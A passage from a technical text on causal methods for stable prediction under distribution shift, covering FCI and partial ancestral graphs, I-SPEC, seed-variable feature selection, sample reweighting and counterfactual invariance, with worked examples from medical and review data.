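In most problems, as with bicycle rentals, modellers cannot draw every arrow with confidence. Subbaswamy and Saria designed I-SPEC for this situation. An algorithm first learns as much of the graph as independence tests can determine. The modeller then declares which variables are mutable, and I-SPEC keeps only predictions that are stable in every graph consistent with the tests.

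### Equivalence classes

Different causal graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and graphs that do so form a *Markov equivalence class*. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, give the example of X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ and X₁ ← X₂ → X₃. In all three, X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂, and no other independence holds. The collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ instead implies that X₁ and X₃ are independent without conditioning.

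Under faithfulness, independence tests on enough data identify the causal graph's Markov equivalence class. According to *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), observational data cannot distinguish between the graphs in this class, but background knowledge can rule some out.

Hidden variables make the classes larger. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share one hidden cause, and X₂ and X₃ share another. X₁ and X₃ are again independent without conditioning. An algorithm that assumes no hidden variables would return X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, wrongly identifying X₁ and X₃ as causes of X₂.

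A *partial ancestral graph* (PAG) avoids this mistake by showing only what all the graphs in the class have in common. A circle at the end of an edge means that the mark at that end is not the same in every graph in the class.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables, and B does not cause A |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
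| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, share a hidden cause with it, or both |
| A o–o B | Either may cause the other, or they may only share a hidden cause |

In the example, the PAG is X₁ o→ X₂ ←o X₃. The meanings in the table assume no selection, which means that no variable affected who entered the dataset. With selection, the plain end of an arrow can also mean that the variable at that end affected entry.

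### How FCI learns the graph

The standard algorithm for learning a PAG is *Fast Causal Inference*, or FCI. Without a record of smoking, it learns nothing from the lung cancer data, which contain no independences. But suppose the hospital also records exposure to asbestos, which raises the risk of cancer and has no connection with smoking or aspirin. FCI then works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an o–o edge.
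2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables that makes the two independent, trying small sets first. Delete the edge if such a set exists, and keep a note of the set. Asbestos and aspirin are independent without conditioning. Asbestos and chest pain are independent given cancer and aspirin together.
3. Find each variable that has edges to two others with no edge between them. If it was not in the set that separated those two, it is a collider, so put arrowheads at it. Cancer was not needed to separate asbestos from aspirin, so both edges get an arrowhead at cancer.
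4. Search again with larger sets, which hidden variables can make necessary, and then redo the arrowheads.
5. Apply ten further rules to settle as many of the remaining circles as possible. Cancer was in the set that separated asbestos from chest pain, so it is not a collider between them, and the edge must be cancer → chest pain. Another rule gives aspirin → chest pain.

The result is asbestos o→ cancer ←o aspirin, with arrows from both cancer and aspirin to chest pain. Recording one more cause of cancer has determined most of the edge ends. No further independence test could determine the rest, because FCI is complete, which means that each remaining circle is an arrowhead in some graph in the class and a plain end in another.

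These guarantees assume perfect tests. With real samples, tests that condition on many variables often miss associations, and Colombo and colleagues note that FCI tends to find too many colliders. The second search also becomes infeasible when the candidate sets contain more than about 30 variables. Their faster variant avoids that search but sometimes produces a less informative graph.

### Visible edges

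An arrow X → Y in a PAG is called *visible* if it rules out a hidden common cause of X and Y. Other arrows leave that possibility open. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) uses visible arrows to estimate effects from a PAG. X → Y is visible if some variable Z has no edge to Y but has an edge with an arrowhead at X. Z may also be connected to X by a chain of colliders, as long as the chain ends with an arrowhead at X and every variable between Z and X has an arrow to Y.

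The edge cancer → chest pain is visible because asbestos has an edge into cancer but none to chest pain. If a hidden factor affected both cancer and chest pain, conditioning on cancer would open the path asbestos → cancer ← hidden factor → chest pain. No set of variables could then separate asbestos from chest pain, and FCI would have kept an edge between them.

Reading other arrows as mechanisms is risky. In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026), Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues analyse a graph like the one in which supply shortages change the aspirin dose, the dose affects pain, and unrecorded heart disease affects both dose and pain. An ancestral graph, the kind a PAG summarises, allows only one edge between two variables. Shortages affect pain only through the dose, but the ancestral graph for this example has an extra arrow from shortages to pain, because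 patients who got a high dose despite a shortage are more likely to have heart disease. Borriero and colleagues prove that the distribution of the outcome given both of its apparent parents is not invariant. In this example, a change in how doctors set the dose would alter it.

### I-SPEC step by step

I-SPEC normally starts with datasets from several environments:

1. Pool the datasets, add a column that records the environment, and run FCI with the constraint that nothing causes the environment.
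2. Declare the mutable variables M. Variables with an edge to the environment node are the candidates, but the modeller can choose fewer.
3. For each set Z of other features, check whether a single formula gives P(Y | Z, do(M)) in every graph of the class.
4. Fit the formulas that pass, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

Intervening on M deletes the arrows into the mutable variables in every graph of the class, so any distribution that passes step 3 is stable whichever graph is correct. If faithfulness holds, step 3 also finds every stable feature set that a method without a graph could find by comparing environments.

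Checking the graphs one at a time is rarely possible, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, showed how to calculate effects directly from the PAG. I-SPEC uses a later algorithm of theirs that extends the ID algorithm to PAGs and conditional distributions. When Subbaswamy and Saria published I-SPEC, nobody had proved that this algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists.

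Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, report that Jaber and colleagues later derived a complete method for data without selection. Chen and Mooij provide a complete method that also allows selection. It fails only if the class contains a graph in which the effect is not identifiable. This extension matters here because hospital data usually involve selection, but its formulas describe only the selected population, such as patients who reach intensive care.

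### The four-variable example

Subbaswamy and Saria illustrate the method with a graph of the same shape as the lung cancer graph with asbestos added. In their notation, Y is the target (cancer), X₁ the mutable variable (aspirin), X₂ an effect of both (chest pain) and X₃ a recorded cause of the target (asbestos).

With data from two hospitals, the hospital is associated with aspirin use but not with cancer. Aspirin is therefore a collider between them, which turns the last uncertain mark on that edge into an arrowhead: aspirin ↔ cancer. I-SPEC then finds

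P(Y | X₂, X₃, do(X₁)) = P(Y | X₃) P(X₂ | Y, X₁) / Σ_Y P(Y | X₃) P(X₂ | Y, X₁).

This is the formula from graph surgery, except that the cancer rate now depends on exposure to asbestos. The only nonempty stable feature set is {X₃}, so a method restricted to feature sets would have to use P(Y | X₃) and ignore chest pain.

They simulated a linear version in which a hidden variable U affects the target with strength 5 and X₁ with strength α. The training data came from environments with α = 4 and α = 8. The table shows the mean squared errors that their equations imply.

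| Predictor | α = 8 | α = 4 | α = 0 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| P(Y given X₃) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| I-SPEC | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Here X₃ is almost useless, since always predicting the mean also has an error of about 0.26. Using the stable mechanism P(X₂ | Y, X₁) halves the error. The model with all features is still the most accurate if α is between about 1.5 and 12.

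### With only one dataset

I-SPEC can also work with one dataset. FCI then runs without an environment column, and the user must choose the mutable variables from prior knowledge alone. Subbaswamy and Saria describe this version in a paragraph but do not test it. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* allows a single training distribution only if the graph is known, and otherwise assumes several.

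The lung cancer example shows what the missing column costs. From one hospital, FCI learns only aspirin o→ cancer, so aspirin might cause cancer, share a hidden cause with it, or both. Each possibility leads to a different stable prediction. For the patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, and with the figures used earlier for graph surgery, the possibilities are:

| Relation between aspirin and cancer | Stable prediction of the patient's risk |
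|---|---|
| Hidden common cause only | 62.5% |
| Aspirin causes cancer, no hidden common cause | 74.6% |
| Both | Somewhere between 53% and 92% |

The last row gives a range because, if aspirin can cause cancer, we cannot tell from the data how many of the patients who didn't take it would have developed cancer if they had. Half the patients took aspirin and 37% of those had cancer, which is 18.5% of all patients. If everyone took aspirin, the cancer rate could therefore be anywhere from 18.5%, if none of the other half developed cancer, to 68.5%, if all of them did. Among patients with chest pain, the range is 53% to 92%.

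No single formula covers all three rows, so I-SPEC should return nothing. But if the modeller knows that aspirin does not cause lung cancer, the circle becomes an arrowhead, and aspirin → chest pain becomes visible through the chain asbestos o→ cancer ↔ aspirin. I-SPEC can then use the same formula as with two hospitals, without needing the second dataset.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

A modeller without that knowledge could still report the possible answers. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) bounds effects when only a PAG is known, and also considers listing the relevant graphs and bounding the effect in each. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) covers graphs with no hidden variables in which background knowledge has oriented some of the edges. It gives a complete algorithm for identifying conditional effects, and lists the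 possible values when an effect is not identifiable. Neither method trains a predictor, but a hospital could see from a range like the one in the table how much depends on the unsettled arrow.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* bounds a classifier's error rather than a patient's risk. In one of its examples, a classifier has error rates of 1% and 4% in two training environments but 49% in a third, because it relies on a variable whose mechanism changes. A classifier that uses only the target's causes has an error rate of 20% in every environment, while one that uses a single effect of the target, whose mechanism is fixed, has an error rate of only 3% to 5%.

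To find the worst case without data from the third environment, the method replaces the hidden variables with a finite list of ways each variable could respond to its causes. A yes-or-no variable X can take two values, and a yes-or-no target can respond to X in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X, which gives eight combinations. The method then searches for the probabilities of these combinations that fit the training data and produce the largest error.

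The calculation requires a full selection diagram. It allows for uncertainty about how a declared mechanism will change, but not about the arrows. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), which bounds the effects of actions in a new environment, has the same limitation. To apply such bounds to a PAG, one would also have to take the worst case over every graph the PAG represents.

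### The intensive-care study

Subbaswamy and Saria's main test used records of 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data: 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission and three chronic diseases.

The researchers added one simulated feature, whether laboratory tests took place in the morning or at night. At Hospital 1, 65% of the patients who died and 40% of the survivors had morning tests. At Hospital 2 the figure was 50% for both groups, and at Hospital 3 it was 40% for the patients who died and 65% for the survivors.

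FCI found 12 variables whose mechanisms might differ between the hospitals. The researchers declared only two of them, type of admission and laboratory time, mutable. They argued that predictions should not depend on administrative policy but should respond to clinically meaningful changes, such as different treatments that alter patients' bicarbonate levels. For comparison, they ran I-SPEC with all 12 variables declared mutable.

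The models were logistic regressions trained at Hospital 1. The table shows the median AUC over 100 random splits of the data.

| Model | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Guarding against every detected shift | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| I-SPEC with two mutable variables | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

I-SPEC did slightly better than the full model at the two new hospitals and clearly worse at the first. Guarding against everything did worst at all three, even at Hospital 3, where the link between laboratory time and death had reversed. The more useful result is that performance depended heavily on which variables were treated as mutable, which the algorithm could not determine.

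The researchers also compared models trained at different hospitals by how similarly they ranked the same patients. The median rank correlation was 0.82 for models using all features, 0.86 for I-SPEC and 0.90 for the most cautious model. The lowest correlation between two models using all features was 0.34.

However, the study does not test learning from one dataset. The predictors were trained at a single hospital, but FCI learned the graph from the pooled records of all three, including the two used as new environments. The researchers also created the strongest shift themselves and then declared it.

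The edge between death and laboratory time is the only one in the learned graph that can be checked against the truth, because the researchers generated laboratory time from death and the hospital. The correct edge is death → laboratory time, but FCI returned death ↔ laboratory time, which wrongly implies that death does not affect laboratory time. This may reflect the algorithm's tendency to find too many colliders, since nine of the ten variables with an edge to death had two-headed arrows. The error did no harm here, because leaving out laboratory time is right in either case.

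### Knowing only the confounders and mediators

Some modellers know little about the arrows among their features but know which recorded variables are confounders. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, shows that this knowledge is enough in linear models where the target affects the features, as a disease affects its symptoms. The method resembles counterfactual normalization but does not need the full graph.

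For each feature, the modeller fits a regression on the target Y and the confounders C in the training data:

feature = constant + bY + cC + noise.

The modeller then subtracts cC, for new patients as well, and the predictor uses only the adjusted features.

The arrows among the features do not matter, because the regression captures total effects. Suppose age affects both temperature and heart rate, and temperature also affects heart rate. Regressing heart rate on the disease and age gives the whole effect of age, including the part that passes through temperature, so subtracting this effect removes both the direct and indirect parts. The same regression can include *mediators*, variables through which the target affects the features. The modeller then subtracts the mediators' effects to keep only the target's direct influence, or leaves them in if the indirect influence is also stable.

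It might seem sufficient to adjust the training data, so that the model never learns the confounded association. Chaibub Neto proves that it is not. In a simple case, let Y and C have variance 1, and let the feature be Y + C + noise, also with variance 1 for the noise. Suppose selection makes the covariance of Y and C 0.8 in the training data and −0.8 in the new environment. The mean squared errors are:

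| Features adjusted | Training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Training data only | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Training and new data | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. Adjusting only the training data is the worst option in the new environment, because the new features still contain C.

Simulations with ten features and one confounder showed the same pattern. The fully adjusted model's error stayed constant as the covariance went from 0.8 to −0.8. When the variance of the target also changed, its error changed too, but less than the alternatives' errors did.

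The method requires linear effects, which Chaibub Neto calls an important drawback, and data on every confounder. It also requires the confounders to be correctly identified. If a supposed confounder is an effect of the features, its regression coefficient does not measure an influence on them, and the subtraction can introduce a new unstable association.

### Missing, superfluous and reversed arrows

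Some mistakes in a graph do more harm than others. An extra arrow is usually as safe for formulas as for feature sets, but the method may find fewer formulas or wider bounds. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with a treatment and two instruments. With the correct graph, the effect lay between 0.01 and 0.41. One extra arrow widened the range to between −0.23 and 0.59, and two widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67, but both still contained the range from the correct graph.

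A guarantee can be false if the graph is missing an arrow, including one from a cause that the modeller never thought of. Such a cause can make even a predictor based on true causes unstable, as the genetic factor did in the tar example. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) attributes this instability to the distribution of the unrecorded causes given the recorded ones, which can differ between environments.

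Reversing an arrow can make unstable features look stable and stable ones look unstable. Suppose depression causes insomnia, and the mechanism of insomnia is mutable. At a clinic where half the patients are depressed, and where 90% of the depressed patients and 10% of the others have insomnia, 90% of the patients with insomnia are depressed. At an otherwise identical clinic where night shifts raise the rate of insomnia among the others to 60%, only 60% of the patients with insomnia are depressed. P(depression | insomnia) is therefore unstable, and the stable prediction is the overall rate of depression. A modeller who drew insomnia → depression would conclude that P(depression | insomnia) is stable and reject the overall rate.

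### Testing a graph on one dataset

The first clinic's data could not reveal this error, because an arrow in either direction fits any association between two variables. A reversal is detectable only if it changes which independences the graph implies. In the graph with asbestos, for example, drawing chest pain → cancer would imply that asbestos and chest pain are independent, but they would be associated in the data.

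Some missing causes can be detected for the same reason. Graph surgery could not use chest pain when unrecorded heart disease affected both aspirin use and pain. A modeller who overlooked the heart disease would trust a false formula. If asbestos exposure were recorded, the mistake would show up as an association between asbestos and chest pain among patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use.

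Graphs with fewer arrows imply more independences and are easier to refute, as *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) notes. The number of tests can be large, but many are redundant. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) describes a graph with hidden variables that implies 753 independences, of which only five need testing.

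Real graphs rarely pass every test of the independences they imply. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) reports that graphs drawn by experts can violate a surprisingly large share of these independences, partly because the experts overlooked confounders and partly because the tests raise false alarms. The number of violations is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The paper proposes shuffling the variable names in the graph many times and comparing the original graph's violations with those of the shuffled versions. A graph that does no better than its shuffled versions contains little information about the data. The comparison does not depend on who drew the graph, so it could also screen a graph proposed by a language model. However, it cannot choose between graphs in the same equivalence class or check whether the modeller has declared the right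 variables mutable.

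## Starting from one known cause

A modeller who cannot draw a causal graph may still know one cause of the target. Someone predicting crime rates, for example, might know that income is a cause. *Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses one such known cause, the *seed variable*, to separate the other causes from the non-causes.

The method removes associations that selection creates. Suppose that smoking and working with asbestos both cause a lung disease. In one district, half the people smoke and half work with asbestos, independently. The disease affects 10% of people with neither cause, 40% of people with one and 70% of people with both. Half the people live near the hospital, and distance has no effect on the disease. The hospital's records cover everyone with the disease, all the healthy people who live nearby and a quarter of the healthy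 people who live far away. In the records, 40% of the people nearby have the disease, compared with 73% of those far away, so a model trained on them would predict a higher risk for people who live far away.

The table shows the percentage of smokers in each group in the records.

| Group | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lives nearby | 69% | 38% |
| Lives far away | 69% | 38% |
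| Works with asbestos | 64% | 33% |
| Does not work with asbestos | 80% | 40% |

Among people with the same disease status, smoking is unrelated to distance but related to asbestos. This follows from d-separation:

- **Non-cause:** smoking → disease → in the records ← distance. Everyone in the dataset is in the records, so selection has opened this path at its collider. Conditioning on disease closes it.
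- **Cause:** smoking → disease ← asbestos. Disease is the collider here, so conditioning on it opens the path.

The algorithm therefore tests whether each feature is independent of the seed given the target. It ranks the features by p-value, with the strongest evidence of dependence first, and trains a model on the top k. This takes one test per feature, whereas the number of tests needed to learn a whole graph can grow exponentially. The test still works when some other causes are missing from the data, although the predictions are less accurate.

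The seed provides information that one dataset cannot. In the earlier binary example, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label under both processes, so the test discards whichever feature is not the seed.

### Premises and hard cases

The argument needs five premises:

1. P(target | causes) is the same in every environment, and non-causes add no information once the causes are known.
2. Causes and non-causes are independent before selection.
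3. The seed is a direct cause of the target.
4. Selection depends only on the target and on non-causes.
5. Faithfulness holds, so an open path produces an association.

Li and colleagues state the first three as assumptions. The fourth is part of their graph, and they use the fifth in the proof without naming it.

The first and fourth premises conflict. In the district, 70% of smokers who work with asbestos have the disease. In the records, the figure is 79% overall because many healthy people are missing, with 70% for those nearby and 90% for those far away. Selection on the target has changed P(disease | causes), much as a change in the target's own mechanism would. When selection links the target to a non-cause, both premises can hold only if the causes completely determine the target. Dropping distance still helps in this example, because predicting 79% for everyone in this group is closer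 on average to the true 70% than predicting 70% for half of them and 90% for the rest.

The second premise fails if the seed and a non-cause share a hidden cause. Suppose stress makes people smoke and drink coffee, and coffee has no effect on the disease. The path smoking ← stress → coffee stays open given the disease, so the test classifies coffee as a cause. This does little harm if the model also uses smoking, because coffee then adds no information about the disease. But if the hospital recruits healthy volunteers in its café, coffee also affects selection. Coffee's association with the disease is then partly spurious, and the test still does not exclude coffee.

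Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2022) make a narrower claim in the later journal version, *Stable Prediction with Leveraging Seed Variable*. They distinguish *isolated* non-causes, which have no causal connection to the causes, from *linked* ones, which may have one. They prove only that the test removes isolated non-causes, and they assume that linked ones do not affect selection. If coffee does affect selection, even distance can pass as a cause, through the path smoking ← stress → coffee → in the records ← distance.

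A wrong seed can reverse the result. With distance as the seed, the test would discard smoking and asbestos and keep any other non-cause that affects selection. An effect of the target is also a bad seed. Li and colleagues describe ears and whiskers as causes of the label "cat", but if the label is the animal's species, it causes both. Ears and whiskers could then be independent given the label, in which case a test with ears as the seed would discard whiskers.

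Faithfulness can fail when causes are correlated. Suppose the target is the sum of two causes and some noise, where each cause has variance 1, their correlation is 0.5 and the noise has variance 1.5. The target's variance is then 4.5, and its covariance with each cause is 1.5. If all the variables are normally distributed, the covariance of the two causes given the target is

0.5 − (1.5 × 1.5) / 4.5 = 0.

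The test would discard a true cause, because conditioning on the target creates a negative association that cancels the positive one. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation can make a real dependence too weak to detect.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing, 2020) gives a related method for time series that allows hidden common causes. The method uses two conditional independence tests per candidate, and its guarantees hold under certain restrictions on the graph.

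### Experiments with the seed method

Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with 10 to 80 features, 30% of which were causes of the target. They selected cases so that one non-cause was positively associated with the target in the training data. The strength and direction of this association varied across the test environments. Each method in the table below chose k features for a linear model, with k set to the true number of causes, which a real user would not know.

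Each cell gives the average error, then the stability error. The average error is the mean of the root mean squared error across the test environments. The stability error is its standard deviation across those environments, so a model with equally large errors in every environment still has a low stability error. LASSO is a form of linear regression that drops weak features, and global balancing is the reweighting method described in the next part.

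| Features | LASSO | Global balancing | Seed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 / 0.506 | 0.413 / 0.019 | 0.413 / 0.019 |
| 20 | 1.055 / 0.541 | 1.055 / 0.541 | 0.644 / 0.049 |
| 40 | 1.170 / 0.618 | 1.132 / 0.594 | 0.879 / 0.111 |
| 80 | 1.177 / 0.619 | 1.167 / 0.612 | 1.017 / 0.160 |

With 80 features, the seed method's advantage in average error shrank, but its errors still varied much less, mainly because it avoided the one unstable feature. It ranked that feature 77th out of 80, while global balancing ranked it first. The seed method did worse than the baselines when the spurious association in the test data resembled the one in training, because the baselines could use it.

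The simulation suited the method because the selection rule used the target and one isolated non-cause, and the target contained little noise, so the conflict between the first and fourth premises hardly mattered. In the 2022 version, Kuang and colleagues added linked non-causes and averaged over 50 datasets. With 20 features, the seed method's average error was 0.827 and its stability error 0.097, compared with 1.056 and 0.545 for LASSO. When they let up to half of the linked non-causes affect selection, every method's error rose, and the seed method's largest advantage fell from more than 1 to less than 0.5.

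Both papers estimated the seed from the training data instead of giving the method a known one. They used a causal effect estimator, which assumes that the data include all the causes. When the 2022 paper used this estimator alone to rank 20 features, the unstable non-cause came second on average. If the seed was the top-ranked feature, the method may sometimes have started from the wrong variable. The experiments therefore show how the method performs with an estimated seed, and do not measure how much expert knowledge would help.

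Both papers also used recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease, about 200 per person. The task was to predict a clinician's score for movement symptoms from age, sex, test time and voice measurements. The researchers trained the models on one group of 21 patients and tested them on that group and on three other groups of seven. LASSO and other correlation-based methods did better on the first group, while the seed method was usually best on the others. However, voice measurements are more plausibly effects of the disease than causes of the symptom score. In theory, with a true cause such as age as the seed, the test would discard pure effects of the target, so good predictions here are weak evidence that the method found causes.

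In a test on house prices, the models learned from houses built between 1960 and 1979. The seed method again did best on houses from periods unlike the training period. Kuang and colleagues describe prediction from causes as "stable but conservative" because it is somewhat less accurate when the test data resemble the training data.

### Reweighting without a seed

Global balancing needs no known cause. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) weights the training cases so that the features become independent of one another. A non-cause that was associated with the target only through its correlation with the causes then loses that association.

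The method applies to yes-or-no features. It treats each feature in turn as if it were a treatment in a trial, and tries to make the other features equally common among cases with and without it. The weights minimise

Σⱼ Σₖ [mean(Xₖ | Xⱼ = 1) − mean(Xₖ | Xⱼ = 0)]²,

where k runs over all features other than j and the means are weighted. The algorithm fits the weights together with a weighted logistic regression, and limits the size of the weights so that a few cases cannot dominate. With unlimited data, one solution is to weight each case by 1 / P(x), where P(x) is the frequency of its combination of features. Every combination then has the same total weight.

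The method requires P(target | causes) to be the same in every environment, and non-causes must add no information about the target once the causes are known. There must also be no unobserved confounders, and every combination of features must be possible. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, so 2,000 cases cannot cover them. Kuang and colleagues show that the expected imbalance grows with the number of features and falls with the number of cases. A second version of their method first compresses the features with a neural network to make balancing easier.

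Under these assumptions, a flexible enough ordinary model would also become stable given enough data, because it would learn that the non-causes add nothing. Reweighting is useful when the model is too simple or there is too little data. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear model whose target also depends on a product of three causes. Ordinary regression uses a correlated non-cause as a stand-in for the missing product, and fails when that correlation changes.

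Their version handles continuous features. It chooses weights Wᵢ and coefficients β to minimise

Σᵢ Wᵢ (Yᵢ − Xᵢβ)²

while keeping the weighted covariances between features small. In a simulation with 2,000 cases and ten features, it reduced the average error from 0.514 to 0.473 and the stability error from 0.090 to 0.012, compared with ordinary regression. It was worse where the spurious association resembled the one in training and much better where the association reversed.

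The 2020 paper also predicted air pollution from weather in ten US states. The reweighted model did worse than the baselines in states similar to the training state and better in very different ones. All the models learned from one state's data, but the researchers chose the settings using data from four, so the test used more than one environment.

### When reweighting works

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains reweighting as a way of selecting features. It defines the *minimal stable variable set* as the smallest set of features that predicts the average target as well as all the features together. With unlimited data and exact weights, a weighted linear regression gives every feature outside this set a coefficient of zero, even if the true relationships are nonlinear. For each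 feature in the set, some choice of weights gives a non-zero coefficient.

"Stable" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the theorem assumes that P(target | all features) never changes. In the binary example, both X₁ and X₂ help predict the label in the training data, so reweighting would keep both, although one is unstable. It would also keep aspirin in the lung cancer example, because aspirin is evidence of unrecorded smoking. Reweighting can therefore remove only features that are redundant in the training distribution.

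Weights that remove only pairwise correlations can leave other kinds of dependence between features. Xu and colleagues found that the algorithm failed to identify the right features with such weights when the target had a complicated nonlinear form and the spurious association was strong. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) instead aims for full independence. It shuffles each feature separately to create artificial cases with independent features, then weights the original cases by the ratio of the artificial distribution to the original one. The algorithm did better with these weights in the same tests.

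Even exact weights reduce the amount of usable information. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) measures this by the effective data size,

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

Suppose a cause and a non-cause each take two equally common values, and agree in 80% of 1,000 cases. Giving all four combinations equal total weight leaves an effective sample size of 640. If they agree in 98% of cases, the effective sample size is only 78, because the 20 cases in which they disagree carry half the weight. Removing a stronger spurious association therefore reduces the effective sample size more. A modeller can see this problem in the weights before deployment. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) uses a similar idea to plan studies of treatment effects, multiplying the sample size of a randomised trial by the factor by which the weights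 increase the variance.

This loss can outweigh the benefit. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated data in which the causes were strongly correlated with one another. With 1,000 cases, the 2020 method of Kuang and colleagues had an average error of 0.600 across test environments, compared with 0.393 for ordinary regression. Much of the loss was unnecessary, because the method also removes harmless correlations among the causes. Averaging ten sets of weights from different random starting points reduced the error to 0.507. With 15,000 cases, the error was 0.391 without averaging and 0.375 with it, compared with 0.382 for ordinary regression. When the causes were less strongly correlated and the non-causes were correlated too, the shuffling method beat ordinary regression even with 1,000 cases, with an error of 0.460 compared with 0.532.

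## Knowing only whether the label causes the input

A seed variable helps only if the dataset lists separate features that could be causes of the target. Many models take a text or an image as input, and nobody can draw a causal graph with a node for every word or pixel. A modeller may still know that some property of the input, such as a film's genre, should not influence the prediction. The modeller may also know whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use this knowledge to train a more stable model from one dataset.

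### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often test a model by changing a detail that should not matter. For example, a model that measures how positive a review is should give the same score to "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Veitch and colleagues express this kind of *stress test* as a definition. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the nuisance attribute, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

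f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

They give one example in which the input causes the label and one in which the label causes the input. In the first, an online shop predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading the text, so the input causes the label (the *causal direction*). The nuisance attribute is sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

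Suppose a film site predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of the review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. This is the *anti-causal direction*. The nuisance attribute is genre, so replacing a comedy actor's name with the name of an actor from romantic films should not change the prediction.

A text has topics, tone, length and many other hidden aspects. Instead of listing them, Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to their causal connections:

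| Part of the input | Does Z affect it? | Direct causal link with Y? | Possible example in film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free part | no | yes | praise that suits any genre |
| Nuisance part | yes | no | names of genres |
| Mixed part | yes | yes | "hilarious", which praises a comedy |

The modeller does not have to identify these parts. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the free part.

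An ordinary model also uses the nuisance part if Z and Y are associated in the training data. Confounding can create this association. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more willing to vote a review helpful. Selection can also create it. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high ratings in that dataset.

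### What each direction implies

A dataset contains only one version of each review, so we cannot check directly whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant. But the causal graph implies independences between the free part and Z, which we can derive by d-separation. The predictions of an invariant model must satisfy them too.

In the anti-causal direction, Y affects the free part, and nothing else connects the free part to Z. Every path between them therefore begins

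free part ← Y.

Because this arrow points out of Y, Y is never a collider on such a path, so conditioning on Y closes every one. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy the *conditional requirement* that f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Among films with the same rating, for example, its predictions must have the same distribution for comedies and for romances. The requirement applies whether confounding or selection links Y to Z.

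In the causal direction with confounding, the paths are

- free part → Y ← common cause → Z
- free part → Y ← mixed part ← Z

Y is a collider on both paths, so they are closed unless we condition on Y. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy the *marginal requirement* that f(X) is independent of Z.

Conditioning on the label would be a mistake here. Suppose half of the product reviews are positive and about books, the other half are negative and about clothes, and half of each group are detailed. Readers find 90% of the detailed and 50% of the brief book reviews helpful, compared with 50% of the detailed and 10% of the brief clothing reviews. Detail is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so a model that relies only on detail meets the marginal requirement. But among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed. The model therefore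 violates the conditional requirement, even though sentiment does not influence its predictions.

Selection in the causal direction creates the path

free part → Y → in the dataset ← Z.

This path is open because every case is in the dataset, and conditioning on Y closes it. The conditional requirement therefore applies again, but only under two restrictions. Y and Z must not be confounded, because conditioning on Y would open the path through the common cause. The association must also be *purely spurious*, meaning that the rest of the input gives no further information about Y once the free part and Z are known. Otherwise conditioning on Y would open the path through the mixed part. The theorem gives no requirement if there is both confounding and selection.

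When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the marginal requirement is demographic parity and the conditional one is equalized odds. Counterfactual invariance is then equivalent to counterfactual fairness, so the causal direction determines which of these two statistical fairness criteria a counterfactually fair model must meet.

### The penalty and how the wrong one does harm

To enforce a requirement, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

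prediction error + λ × penalty.

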